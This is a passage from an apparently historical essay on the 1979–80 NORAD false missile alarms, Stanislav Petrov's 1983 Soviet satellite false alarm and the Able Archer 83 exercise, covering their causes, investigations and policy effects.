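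Brown explained the fault to Carter four days later in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). To test its lines, NORAD constantly sent the other posts a message in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A small computer that prepared these messages had begun replacing zeros with 2s at random, so that 000 might become 002 or 200. The false numbers never appeared on NORAD's own warning display, and NORAD could not see what it was sending to the other posts.

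Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts had recognised the error within minutes. The sensors showed nothing, the numbers didn't fit the pattern of a real attack, and each post was seeing a different attack. In November officers had relied much more on the sensors to spot the error, because the simulation was realistic and the same picture had appeared everywhere at once.

The alert procedures continued after people had stopped believing the warning. According to the senators, the Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But such a conference also started measures to protect the forces, so the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no attack, and it stayed up for several hours.

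The first sign of trouble was a six-second false reading on 28 May. NORAD investigated, but nobody alerted any forces. After the 3 June alarm, technicians installed software to catch the error and ran the system in the same configuration, hoping to reproduce it. The error recurred on the afternoon of 6 June. The new software did not catch it immediately, and SAC again sent its crews to start their engines, even though the display was already known to be unreliable. According to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), officers did not escalate to a threat assessment conference this time, but government auditors later listed one for that day.

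Investigators blamed a 46-cent integrated circuit, though they never quite proved it. In July Brown told Carter that NORAD's tests had not made the suspect circuit fail again, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence. The contractor Ford Aerospace later concluded that the chip was the cause. But random 2s in the missile counts do not explain why the reserve post's displays showed 9,000 missiles on 28 May, or why the Pentagon's showed six on 6 June. Even if the chip was at fault, it could cause a false alarm only because the routine line check was designed to look like an attack warning.

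### The call to Brzezinski

The most famous story about these alarms is one of the least certain. Robert Gates, a former National Security Council staff member who later ran the CIA, told it in his 1996 memoir as Brzezinski had told it to him. Odom called Brzezinski at three in the morning to say that about 250 Soviet missiles were on their way, then called again to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski let his wife sleep because he thought everyone would be dead in half an hour. He was a minute away from calling Carter when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems had detected nothing.

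Gates blamed exercise tapes, which suggests that the call came in November 1979, the date used by the National Security Archive in 2012 and UPI (2019). Kimball puts the call on 3 June 1980. June fits better because that alarm began at the right hour and lasted about half an hour, long enough for three calls, and 2,200 is the sort of number that a fault turning zeros into 2s would produce. Odom was also certainly listening that night. He commented that he had monitored the Pentagon's conference call and found it "eerie", according to documents that the National Security Archive released in 2020.

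Dating the call to June is also difficult, because by the time the Pentagon called the threat assessment conference, every command post was convinced that the data were false, and it is hard to see why Odom would have reported an all-out attack. He had also taken a real call at four in the morning on 3 October 1979, when a radar tracking a falling rocket body generated a report of a missile launched off Oregon. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) quotes him wondering "how to use the remaining four or five minutes". Brzezinski or Gates may have combined several nights into one story. Some such call probably did take place in June, but its more dramatic details depend on Gates's retelling of Brzezinski's memory.

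### Newspapers, Carter and Brezhnev

*The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* reported the November alarm on 11 November. Pentagon briefers said that someone at NORAD had loaded an exercise tape by mistake. But NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the failure, and in March 1980 he still did not know whether a person, the computer or both had caused it.

Officials also told the *Times* that the alert was "deemed insufficiently urgent to warrant notifying top Government or military officials", a line that appears in NTI's *Error Alerts U.S. Forces To a False Missile Attack* (1979). The National Security Archive objects that Brzezinski had been woken. That objection fails if the call came in June, but the briefing was still misleading. The Pentagon had held a threat assessment conference, which was meant to bring in the most senior officers, and the president's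 emergency aircraft had taken off.

The statement does seem to have been true of President Carter, who wrote on Brown's memorandum, "This was a serious mistake and should have been reported to me immediately." *National Security Policy*, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, records the note. It also records a complaint from Brzezinski's deputy, David Aaron, that Brown's explanation was an "unbelievable fuzzy-ball" from which nobody could tell what had happened.

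The same thing worried the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev. In a secret message to Carter on 14 November, he called the false alarm "fraught with a tremendous danger". Press reports that American leaders had not known of it at the time especially concerned him. Brzezinski's staff and the Pentagon took charge of the reply. In *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, Odom pointed out that the Soviet news agency TASS was repeating the message's arguments, and he took the message for the "opening shot in a propaganda campaign".

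Marshall Shulman, who advised the secretary of state on Soviet policy, thought the Soviets had good reason to worry. He wrote that false alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about them disturbed him. He dismissed the proposed reply as "kindergarten stuff". Others at the State Department feared that a cavalier answer would unsettle European allies, who were then debating whether to accept new American missiles. But Secretary of State Cyrus Vance approved the harsher text by accident and did not want to reopen the matter. On 4 December a fairly junior official gave the Soviet embassy a message that called Brezhnev's complaint "inaccurate and unacceptable" and insisted that American forces were under reliable control. The Soviets replied that they had expressed a "profound and natural concern" and had not wanted an argument.

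Brezhnev may well have wanted propaganda, but Carter had written much the same complaint by hand. The public did not know that either man was alarmed. Later that month Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan, ending the chance of a calmer discussion.

### The "human safeguards" argument

After the alarm of 3 June, the Pentagon wrote to the chairmen of the Senate and House Armed Services Committees. In *Missile Warning Incident*, Brzezinski told Carter that the text would also serve "as a contingency press release if the incident leaks". The incident leaked, and the *Post* ran the story on 6 June. The false missile warnings recurred that afternoon.

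The next day Brown told Carter that the failures "weaken further my confidence in the computer system" and that he considered the situation "very serious". He promised to be "brutally honest internally" but wanted to make the repairs "with a minimum of publicity", partly because the Soviets might lose respect for American command and control, which he regarded as part of the deterrent. He also assured Carter that the United States would not attack on false information, so he believed the reassurance he later gave the public.

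Brown (1980), in *False Missile Alerts*, gave the public version a week later. Warning computers would sometimes make mistakes, he wrote, but trained people checked the results, and there was "no chance" that they would do anything irreversible based on ambiguous computer data. He also compared the alerts favourably with the old airborne alert. By 1980 SAC kept its armed bombers on the ground, because the warning system was good enough to give them time to get away. The comparison was fair, but bombers on the ground had to react to any warning, however unlikely. Stopping the flights had ended one kind of accident but made SAC more dependent on the computers that were now failing.

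People had caught every error, but the argument was weak because it treated each false alarm as further proof of safety, so only a disaster could have disproved it. In November Brown had told Carter that "the systems worked as designed", the same phrase the Pentagon used in 1981 about the bombs at Yuba City.

Reporters asked whether Soviet officers who saw American forces going on alert might put their own on alert, and so start a chain reaction. An unnamed defence official could only hope that the Soviets had "the safeguards we do". American officers could check a false warning against their own satellites and radars, but Soviet officers had no comparable way to learn that American bomber crews were starting their engines because of a computer fault.

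Inside the White House, Odom briefly sought a larger response to the alarms. Just after the June failures, he urged Brzezinski in *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies* to set up an outside commission. He argued that the military could not be left to investigate itself and that critics would not accept an internal review by Brown. He suggested the former defence secretary James Schlesinger as chairman, partly to give the inquiry a Republican name and partly to keep Schlesinger from criticising the administration all summer. He also wanted Carter to sign a pending directive on nuclear targeting, because doing so might help defuse the NORAD issue in the press.

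Odom briefly acted as one of Kingdon's policy entrepreneurs, and his manoeuvring had a serious idea behind it. He compared the American war plan to the German and Russian plans of 1914, which nobody could reverse once they had started. He wanted forces and commanders that could survive an attack and respond when the president chose, "not in the five or ten minutes provided by NORAD". A government that could wait would have much less to fear from a false alarm.

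Brown got his own panel of computer experts instead, and within six weeks Odom was defending that arrangement. In July Stuart Eizenstat, Carter's domestic policy adviser, proposed a White House study of accidental nuclear war, thinking it might help Carter politically to seem in charge. Odom (1980), in *Meeting with Eizenstat on WH Study of Accidental Nuclear War*, argued against it. Aides feared "political trouble for the President" and a Pandora's box. Odom thought a study would satisfy few people and might start arguments about weaknesses in the command system, "debates we cannot win". He knew of no great public demand for one. He wrote approvingly that they had so far kept the matter "in the Pentagon where it belongs".

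### How close was war?

Congress had meanwhile begun its own inquiry. On 20 June John Stennis, chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, asked Hart, a Democrat, and Goldwater, a Republican, to investigate, and they reported on 9 October. They wrote that the June alarms had "in no way" brought the United States close to unleashing nuclear war. They said that people had recognised the machinery's errors, and that many further steps under senior control lay between a crew starting its engines and flying to its target. They considered SAC's response prudent.

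They were more troubled by the confusion after the officers knew the data were false, because stray data might come just before a real attack. Brown, too, had told Carter that he did not want repeated false alarms to cause officers to ignore a real one. Both fears were reasonable, but they conflicted with the fear of accidental war. A warning system that makes people slower to react to false attacks may also make them slower to react to real ones, and in 1980 the officials in charge worried at least as much about reacting too slowly to a real attack as about reacting to a false one.

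In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that officials were far too confident. He thought the same errors might have looked quite different if the Soviets had been testing missiles at the time, or if relations had been worse. He saw the alarms as symptoms of deeper flaws in the command system's design, which officials avoided confronting by blaming a cheap chip or a misplaced tape. Bruce Blair, a missile launch officer turned scholar, thought war planners had weakened an important safeguard in the late 1970s by adding an option to launch while under attack, which left less time to wait for confirmation that an attack was real.

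Hart and Goldwater have the stronger argument about the June alarms. No sensor supported the warning, NORAD's own display was blank, and the president was never asked to decide anything. But their report concentrated on June, which was the easier case. In November, NORAD's own screens had shown a coherent but false picture of an attack.

Sagan's worry about missile tests also had some basis in fact. *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980) described a Soviet training launch from the Kuril Islands on the night of 14 March 1980. For a few minutes, one missile's possible impact area included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Officers settled the matter in five minutes. If the chip had failed that night instead of eleven weeks later, the satellites would have detected real Soviet launches while the screens showed false ones. Officers would probably still have noticed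 the difference between a few missiles and 2,020, but they would have lost their quickest way of dismissing the warning. This doesn't mean war was likely in 1979 or 1980, but the calm outcome depended partly on whether real missiles were in flight at the time.

### Repairs and remits

The repairs were real, and some went beyond replacing parts.

| Weakness | Change |
|---|---|
| Staff tested software on the computers that ran the live displays | A separate test facility in Colorado Springs |
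| Line checks had the format of an attack warning | A new format with no missile counts |
| NORAD could not see what it was sending | A display of outgoing messages, and an alarm when a real warning went out |
| A fault could alter a message on its way out | Software that compared the outgoing message with the original data |
| SAC's duty officer had to alert crews at any sign of attack | Under most conditions, he first compared NORAD's data with the sensors' |
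| Command posts had no permanent voice link for checking displays | A telephone circuit that stayed open |

The change at SAC did the most to keep a computer error from setting military forces in motion. The test facility was the most expensive change, at $16 million, and it shows how an alarm could speed up a decision. NORAD officers told Hart after the November alarm that they had already asked for a separate computer for testing, but their superiors had refused for lack of money. Once senior officials wanted the facility, approvals that normally took 12 to 18 months took less than two months. It began operating on 29 September 1980. In Kingdon's terms, the alarms advanced a solution that specialists already had ready.

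The investigators focused on this kind of solution because of their remits. Hart and Goldwater, working for a committee that oversaw the armed forces, recommended putting the warning system's equipment and staff under one commander. They also wanted to exempt the system from the ordinary rules for buying government computers, under which an upgrade took five to seven years. Those rules came from the 1965 Brooks Act, named after Congressman Jack Brooks, who chaired the House Committee on Government Operations. In December 1980 Brooks asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditors, whether his law was to blame.

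The GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) found that procurement had not caused the delay in NORAD's computer programme. A typical programme took about 64 months from request to operation, and NORAD's would take 155, but the buying stage had lasted the usual 34 months and the delay had come afterwards. The auditors blamed divided management and a 1970 decision by the Air Force and the Joint Chiefs to make NORAD use standard military computers that did not suit its work. Their timetable is persuasive, even though the finding was convenient for Brooks, who had asked for it. They also wrote that the false alarms had "nearly caused an international crisis", a much more alarming judgement than the senators', but they did not develop it because Brooks had asked them about computers.

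A subcommittee of Brooks's committee held two days of hearings that May. The published record, *Failures of the North American Aerospace Defense Command's (NORAD) attack warning system* (House Committee on Government Operations, 1981), runs to 440 pages. The next month, a newspaper story, *U.S. early warning system 'a $15 billion bungle'* (Papers Past), described a report on how the Pentagon had bought the wrong computers in the late 1960s. By then the scandal was about waste and incompetence, and nobody had asked these investigators whether the country should keep forces that might have to act on a warning within minutes.

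Attention faded before even the technical problem was fixed. The GAO testified in 1985 that the false events had not stopped and that modern replacement computers would not be ready until 1992 at the earliest. Congress had recommended quarterly progress reports, but the GAO found no evidence that anyone was submitting them.

### The election, the freeze campaign and *WarGames*

The politics of 1980 also favoured repairs. Iranian students had seized the American embassy in Tehran five days before the first alarm, and held hostages until Reagan took office in January 1981. The crisis took up much of Carter's attention but had no direct bearing on the warning system. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the election mattered more. After the invasion, few politicians wanted to argue that American forces were too ready to fight, and Ronald Reagan, Carter's opponent, was attacking him for letting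 them grow weak. A public argument about NORAD's failures could easily have led to another charge of weakness, which helps to explain why Odom feared debates that the administration could not win. Hart and Goldwater's reassuring report appeared less than four weeks before the vote.

A mass movement against nuclear weapons arose soon after the alarms, but there is little sign that they started it or shaped its demand. The nuclear freeze campaign grew out of a proposal that the arms control researcher Randall Forsberg circulated in 1980, and it drew huge crowds in 1982. The alarms gave campaigners an example of the danger, and Jonathan Schell mentioned the faulty chip and the test tape in *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), a bestseller that helped spread fear of nuclear war. But the campaign asked both superpowers to stop testing, building and deploying nuclear weapons. A freeze would have left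 existing missiles at the same readiness and NORAD with the same computers.

There is a better case that *WarGames*, released in June 1983, changed a policy. In the film, a teenager breaks into a NORAD computer and starts a simulation that officers mistake for a Soviet attack, much as real officers briefly did in November 1979. According to Fred Kaplan's *Dark Territory* (2016), Reagan watched it at Camp David and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, whether such a thing could really happen. Vessey replied a week later that the problem was much worse than that. In September 1984 Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145, on the security of government telecommunications and computers.

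The president's viewing of the film fits Kingdon's idea that personal experience can focus a policymaker's attention. The film probably prompted work on the directive, but the content came from specialists who had warned for years about spies intercepting government communications or breaking into computers. The directive dealt with intruders and eavesdroppers, whereas the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 had come from NORAD's own equipment.

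## What happened on Petrov's shift, and how did the world learn of it?

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a siren went off in the bunker of a Soviet warning centre at Serpukhov-15, a secret military settlement about 70 kilometres south-west of Moscow. The computer had registered the launch of an American missile, and it soon registered four more. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, was a 44-year-old engineer who had helped to design and install the centre. Within about five minutes he correctly decided that the alarm was false.

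The evidence for that night is much thinner than that for the NORAD alarms. Historians have no Soviet equivalent of Brown's memoranda to Carter or the Senate report. They rely mainly on interviews Petrov gave from the late 1990s onward, the recollections of one of his commanders, and reconstructions by outside specialists.

### Oko and the sunlit clouds

The bunker's only job was to run a set of satellites called Oko, the Russian for "eye". The Soviet military put Oko on full duty in 1982 although it still had serious faults, according to *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002). Only seven of the first 13 satellites had worked for more than 100 days. Each satellite carried an explosive charge that destroyed it if it lost contact with the ground, and 11 of 31 had blown up this way by the time engineers removed the charges in 1983. Two satellites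 launched that year blew up this way in July and August. Going by Podvig's launch and failure dates, seven were still working in late September.

Oko's sensors could not pick out a rocket's exhaust against the bright surface of the Earth. The designers therefore put the satellites into elongated orbits from which they saw the American missile fields almost edge-on, at the rim of the planet. A missile climbing above the rim would stand out against the blackness of space. The shallow angle also meant that sunlight reflected from the ground had to pass through a great deal of air, which absorbed much of it. Each satellite could watch the fields for about six hours a day before another took over.

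On the night of the alarm, this arrangement seems to have backfired. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, worked out that the satellite on watch, Cosmos 1382, must have been near the top of its orbit over northern Europe. It was night there but still afternoon in Montana, and the satellite, the sun and Malmstrom Air Force Base, the main American missile field, were in line. Clouds normally scatter sunlight in every direction, but near the autumn equinox it could strike high clouds at an angle that made them reflect it straight at the satellite. High clouds also have little air above them to weaken the reflection. First one cloud caught the light, then others, and the computer registered each flash as a missile.

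Forden and colleagues called this a guess, because they had inferred the clouds rather than found a record of them. Podvig later wrote that the Soviet side blamed software that could not cope with reflected sunlight. The two explanations are compatible, since sunlight could have produced the flashes and the software could have failed to reject them. A semi-official Russian history dates a serious false alarm to July 1983, but the mirror effect depends on the sun's position around the equinox, which favours Petrov's date.

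### Why Petrov doubted the warning

Petrov doubted the warning mainly because it showed only five missiles. He had been trained to expect an American attack to begin with a massive strike, and he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with so few missiles and leave the Soviet Union able to hit back with thousands of warheads. He also knew that Oko had flaws, and he thought the warning had passed through the computer's 30 levels of checks too quickly.

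Petrov did not claim that these reasons for doubt amounted to proof. Forden, Podvig and Postol's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (2001), a reprint of the 2000 article, adds some of what he told *The Washington Post*. He said that he and his staff spent the first 15 seconds in shock, and that he then based his decision on "a funny feeling in my gut". In 2013 he said he had never been sure the alarm was false.

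If Petrov decided within five minutes, the lack of ground radar detections can hardly have influenced him, although many accounts, including Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* (2016), give it as another reason for his decision. Soviet radars could detect a missile from Montana only in the second half of its flight, at best some 15 minutes before it landed, so they would also have shown nothing five minutes into a real attack. The lack of detections could confirm his judgement only later.

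Soviet planners had wanted a quicker check. Their 1972 design included a different type of radar, which bounced its signal off the upper atmosphere and could in principle detect launches inside the United States, but these radars never performed well enough to provide one. In November 1979, officers at SAC had been able to check NORAD's display against separate sensors, whereas in the first minutes at Serpukhov-15 Petrov had only the satellites, which he doubted.

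Petrov almost certainly told his superiors about the alert, although NTI's *Russian systems show several missiles inbound from the United States* says he decided not to. According to the 2001 reprint, the computer had already sent the alert automatically to the headquarters of the General Staff, which directed the Soviet armed forces. Forden and colleagues had thought this possible because Petrov's account suggested that the General Staff was telephoning him for more information. General Yuri Votintsev, who commanded the country's missile defence and warning forces, was the first senior officer to hear Petrov's report.

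Petrov told people who already knew about the alarm that it was false, so he wasn't hiding it. This took some nerve, because Oko's designers were proud that a computer assessed the data rather than a person. Petrov was contradicting the computer's assessment on a hunch, during an alert that might have been real.

### Could the alarm have started a war?

The US National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov* says Petrov became known as "the man who saved the world from nuclear war". Physics Today says much the same, and adds that the Soviet Union would almost certainly have retaliated if it had believed the warning. That would be true only if Soviet leaders were ready to launch on warning, meaning to fire their missiles before the enemy's landed.

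Pavel Podvig, a Russian specialist on his country's nuclear forces, admires Petrov's conduct and sees no reason to doubt his story, but doesn't believe that Petrov averted a war. His first reason is that Petrov ran the satellite centre and had no authority over missiles. Above him were the command centre of the early-warning army, then that of the Air Defence Forces, then the General Staff, and only the country's top leaders could have ordered an attack. Podvig is confident that somebody in that chain would have recognised the alarm as false.

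He also argues that the Soviet Union planned to absorb a nuclear attack and retaliate with whatever survived. Even if the General Staff had believed a warning, the warning could have led at most to a preliminary command, which would have made the forces ready to retaliate. The missiles would not have been launched until nuclear weapons exploded on Soviet territory.

The evidence for this comes largely from what the Soviet Union built. Podvig (2003), in *Russian Early-Warning System and Danger of Inadvertent Launch*, points out that Oko could not detect missiles fired from submarines and that the radar network had gaps. A government that meant to launch on warning would have needed to close these gaps. The system was meant to detect a massive attack, and Soviet commanders apparently accepted that it might miss a small one because enough of their forces would survive to retaliate. On this reading,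 a warning of five missiles was among the least likely to provoke a hasty launch.

The timing of the radars supports him too. Even leaders willing to launch on warning could have waited for the radars to confirm the satellite data, and the radars would have shown nothing, so a mistaken launch would have required acting on the satellites alone. In 2006 Russia's mission to the United Nations said that neither superpower would even have considered using nuclear weapons on information from a single system. The Russian government had an interest in sounding reassuring, but its claim agrees with Podvig's independent work.

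Bruce Blair, the critic of American launch-under-attack planning, took a much darker view. He said the Soviet system as a whole expected an attack and was set to retaliate very quickly. He thought top leaders, with only a couple of minutes to decide, would have ordered retaliation if their officers had told them an attack was under way. On American television in 2000, he called the alarm the closest the United States had come to accidental nuclear war.

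Tensions were already high. On 1 September a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner that strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board, among them a member of the US Congress. NATO was about to deploy new missiles in West Germany that could reach Soviet territory within minutes. Documents released by the National Security Archive (2018) show that senior Soviet officials feared, to varying degrees, a Western first strike that autumn. Oleg Kalugin, a former KGB general who knew the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, described the danger that the leadership might conclude an American attack was coming and strike first, even without a warning of incoming missiles.

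The tension also reveals a weakness in Podvig's argument. He writes that Soviet commanders expected any nuclear war to follow a "period of tensions" lasting hours or days, in which they could raise the readiness of their forces. An isolated alarm in a calm month would not have fitted that expectation, but in September 1983 some commanders might have thought the period had already begun. Frightened leaders may also depart from doctrine.

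Podvig still has the better case on whether the Soviet Union would have launched missiles that night. Blair's view depends on Soviet leaders acting on five blips from a new and unreliable satellite system before a second kind of sensor could have confirmed them. The more realistic danger was the preliminary command, because American intelligence might have noticed Soviet forces preparing to fire and had no way of knowing that sunlight on clouds was the cause. American reporters had worried in 1980 about the same chain reaction starting on the American side. Petrov did not know what would have happened if he had confirmed the alarm or said nothing, and Podvig concedes that nobody knows.

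### The blank diary and the new satellite

Petrov's superiors questioned him closely. Petrov said Votintsev praised him at first and promised him a reward. Investigators then reprimanded him for not writing up the incident in the war diary, the log the duty officer was supposed to keep. Votintsev gave a milder account, in which the command had "duly noted" Petrov's correct actions.

Petrov believed that the investigators wanted a scapegoat. He thought it was easier to find fault with an officer's paperwork than to admit that the military had rushed faulty equipment into service. He never received the reward, and he said this was because honouring him would have meant punishing the influential scientists who had built the system. They did not escape criticism entirely, since the semi-official Russian history mentions a "stern conversation" between the defence minister and the chief designer.

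Petrov's superiors moved him to a less sensitive post, and he left the military in 1984. He denied that anyone had forced him out, though some later accounts have made his treatment sound harsher than it was. He then went to work for the institute that had developed the warning system. He also suffered a nervous breakdown.

Engineers changed the hardware and software to filter out reflections of this kind. In March 1984 the Soviet Union launched Cosmos-1546, which reached a fixed position high above the Atlantic in May and could watch the American missile fields around the clock. It viewed them at the same shallow angle as the older satellites but from a different direction, so sunlight was unlikely to cause false alarms in both at once, and operators could check one satellite against another. But the new satellite used the same type of sensor, and reflections could affect it too.

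Forden and colleagues took the date of this launch as support for their theory about the clouds. The alarm may well have hastened the launch, but the plan already existed. According to Podvig's history, the Soviet Union had registered that orbital position in 1981 with the international body that allocates them, and had declared that it would start using it in 1982. The intended occupant was a more advanced satellite that was not ready until 1991. Expense was another reason for the delay. A launch into this higher orbit cost much more, and Oko satellites of the early 1980s lasted only about 20 months on average, until a mid-decade upgrade nearly doubled their working lives. Similarly, officers had requested NORAD's test facility before the alarm that finally got it built.

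There is no sign that the alarm made Soviet leaders reconsider how their forces would respond to a warning. During the 1980s, the military was investing in the ability to fire missiles while an attack was in progress. Such a launch would still have required nuclear explosions on Soviet soil first, but leaders would have had less time to think.

### From a general's memoir to a film

The public could not react in 1983 because it did not know about the alarm. The Goldsboro accident had left wreckage in a field, and the NORAD alarms had launched aircraft and involved officers at several bases, one of whom might have talked. Petrov's alarm left no visible trace outside the chain of command. It happened in a secret settlement in a country where the state controlled the press, and Petrov did not tell even his wife about it for ten years.

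This case most clearly fails Birkland's condition of simultaneous knowledge. Western audiences were unusually ready to listen at the time. The freeze campaign had filled the streets of New York the year before, and the new NATO missiles were due in West Germany within weeks. News that a Soviet computer had registered sunlight as an attack would have reached people who were already arguing about how many minutes of warning each side should have.

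Votintsev revealed the incident, though the date is uncertain. Most accounts say he did so in memoirs published in 1998. But Podvig cites a memoir by Votintsev, "Unknown Forces of the Vanished Superpower", that appeared in a Russian journal of military history in 1993. Podvig uses it as his source for Oko's software problems but refers readers to a 2001 paper by Forden for the false alarm itself, so the 1993 text may not have described the alarm. Even if it did, a journal of this kind would probably have had few readers abroad.

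The incident drew wider attention when BBC television interviewed Petrov in October 1998 and *The Washington Post* published an article by David Hoffman on 10 February 1999. The Soviet Union, which had hidden the alarm, had dissolved seven years earlier, and engineers had corrected the fault in the 1980s.

The decay of Russia's warning system remained a policy concern, because Western analysts worried that it might produce a false alarm that nobody caught. In March 1999, a month after Hoffman's article, the last satellite in the fixed position over the Atlantic stopped working, which left Russia unable to see American launches for almost five hours a day. In May 2001 a fire at Serpukhov-15 cut contact with all four remaining satellites. Forden and colleagues presented Petrov's experience as a warning about the systems that both countries still operated. But Podvig, one of those colleagues,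 argued in 2003 that the decay was less dangerous than it looked, because Russian commanders had never relied on the system and knew how poor it had become.

Most people who heard the story took something simpler from it. *Peace Magazine*, which published the 2001 reprint, told readers that Petrov lived on a pension of about $55 a month and invited them to send him money. The Association of World Citizens, a peace group in San Francisco, gave him an award and $1,000 in 2004 and honoured him again at the United Nations in 2006. In 2007 he toured a preserved American missile site in South Dakota. He received German prizes in 2012 and 2013, and was later the subject of a Danish film, *The Man Who Saved the World*, which mixed documentary with acted scenes. Disarmament diplomats also took up his story.

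He was much less celebrated in Russia. GBH's *The Unsung Soviet Officer Who Averted Nuclear War* (2017) notes that his death in May 2017 went unmarked until September. Retellings have continued, including Korducki's *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (2025), whose title makes a more careful claim than the film's.

The story focused on Petrov partly because he was almost the only source for it. Researchers had no released logs or parliamentary inquiry to draw on, but a retired officer in a Moscow suburb would describe what he had felt. Audiences could also thank a hero, while it was harder to see what they should demand of a government. Some could conclude that a sensible person will catch the machine's mistakes, as Harold Brown had argued in 1980, and others that the world had been lucky in who was on duty. Petrov leaned towards luck. He said his colleagues were professional soldiers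 and would have reported the alarm as a real attack if they had been on his shift. He answered "Nonsense! I was just doing my job" when a *TIME* reporter raised the idea that he was a hero in a 2015 article, reposted by the AI Incident Database.

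## Was Able Archer 83 a near-miss, and did it change Reagan's policy?

Six weeks after Petrov's false alarm, NATO headquarters staff spent several days practising how to request, approve and order the use of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. No computer failed and nobody reported an attack, but Soviet commanders put some of their aircraft in East Germany and Poland on alert. Historians still disagree about whether anyone in Moscow thought the exercise might be cover for a real attack. Some believe that President Reagan learned of Soviet fears and softened his policy because of them, which would mean that this near-miss changed policy while it was still secret.

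### The imaginary war

Able Archer came at the end of Autumn Forge, NATO's annual autumn series of exercises. Earlier parts of the 1983 series used real troops, including 19,000 American soldiers who flew to Europe on 170 flights under radio silence (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015, *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real*). Able Archer itself was a command-post exercise, in which headquarters staff exchanged messages about forces that mostly did not move.

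The exercise's script drew on tensions of the time. In the scenario, as Simon Miles describes it in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), proxy wars in Yemen, Syria and Iran draw in the superpowers, and Soviet troops then invade Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway. On 4 November, the Soviet Army attacks West Germany with chemical weapons. NATO responds with nuclear strikes on East European cities, then launches a much larger nuclear attack when these fail to stop the advance.

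Soviet intelligence listened to this exercise every year and would have heard changes in 1983. A British intelligence report of March 1984, quoted in the State Department's published history of relations with the Soviet Union, lists them. NATO had rewritten the procedures and message formats for moving from conventional to nuclear war. In earlier years, the imaginary forces began the exercise at general alert, the highest level. This time, messages sent beforehand raised them to it from normal readiness, one level at a time. The British counted these messages as part of the exercise and dated it from 2 November, though the main phase ran from 7 to 11 November. Some American aircraft also taxied out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads.

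Miles notes that the National Security Council kept Reagan, Vice President Bush and the Joint Chiefs of Staff out of the exercise to show that it was only a rehearsal. The engagement diary of the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, places her in Bonn for two days of the exercise and in ordinary meetings for much of the rest, although some writers have claimed that she took part.

### RYaN

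The KGB was already looking for signs of a surprise attack. Yuri Andropov, its head and later the Soviet leader, introduced a programme called RYaN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack", in a secret speech to his officers on 25 March 1981. He told them that the international situation had never worsened so sharply, according to the text that the National Security Archive published from Ukrainian KGB files. But that July he told Erich Mielke, head of the Stasi, the East German secret police, that the United States was preparing for war without being willing to start one. He expected the Americans to build up their strength until they could declare checkmate.

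RYaN was based on the idea that a government about to start a nuclear war would change its routine in many small ways. The KGB planned to watch for full car parks at government offices, officials hurrying out of receptions, large blood drives, mass slaughter of livestock and museums sending their treasures away. Older Soviet commanders remembered the German invasion of June 1941, which had caught their country unprepared. They also knew that an exercise could hide an invasion, because the Soviet Union had used one to hide its preparations for invading Czechoslovakia in 1968.

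How much RYaN mattered in November 1983 is one of the main points in dispute. The US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board studied the episode in 1989 and finished its report in February 1990. According to Jones and colleagues, the board described a Soviet computer model with 40,000 weighted factors, which calculated that by 1984 Soviet power had fallen to 45 per cent of American power. The board thought RYaN had become a self-reinforcing cycle in which anxious leaders asked for warning signs, KGB officers abroad sent them, and the reports made the leaders more anxious.

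Miles, using Stasi and other Warsaw Pact files, found RYaN much less impressive. It belonged to a KGB research institute rather than to the departments that ran spies. A month before the exercise, Vladimir Kryuchkov, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence, told the Stasi that the "central and fundamental decisions" about RYaN had not yet been made. The KGB and its allies did not settle on their final list of 292 indicators until 1986. Markus Wolf, who ran the Stasi's foreign spies, considered RYaN a waste of time.

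This is good evidence that no Soviet leader would have started a war on the advice of the RYaN computer. It is weaker evidence against the board's cycle, which people could have produced without the computer. KGB headquarters had sent lists of warning signs to some of its foreign stations in February 1983, and officers there had to report alarming information even when they did not believe it.

### General Perroots and the air alert

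Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, who was head of intelligence for the US Air Force in Europe in 1983, described what he had seen in a January 1989 memorandum, which the State Department printed in an appendix to its history in 2021. On the morning of 5 November 1983, he read a report from the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications. Soviet fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany had gone on alert on the evening of 2 November. Each regiment was to arm one squadron and keep it ready to attack "first-line enemy targets" at 30 minutes' notice. If the order applied throughout East Germany, it covered at least 108 aircraft.

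One squadron at Neuruppin had asked to fly without its electronic jamming pods because of an unexpected weight and balance problem. Perroots's analysts inferred that its ground crews were loading a wartime combination of weapons that they had never loaded before.

Perroots told his commander, General Billy Minter, that the activity was probably a reaction to Able Archer. Minter asked whether to raise the readiness of American forces, and Perroots advised him to wait because the evidence did not justify raising it. American air bases, including their own at Ramstein, were simulating the preparation of aircraft for combat. If Minter had ordered real preparations, Soviet officers would have detected them while looking for a real attack under cover of the exercise.

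Perroots gave this advice without knowing how far the alert extended. On 2 December, three weeks after the exercise ended, a second intelligence message reported that the whole Soviet 4th Air Army, in Poland, had also gone on alert. The chief of the Soviet air forces had ordered this alert, which included "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". Perroots wrote that he was uncertain what he would have advised had he known this. The board called his decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed".

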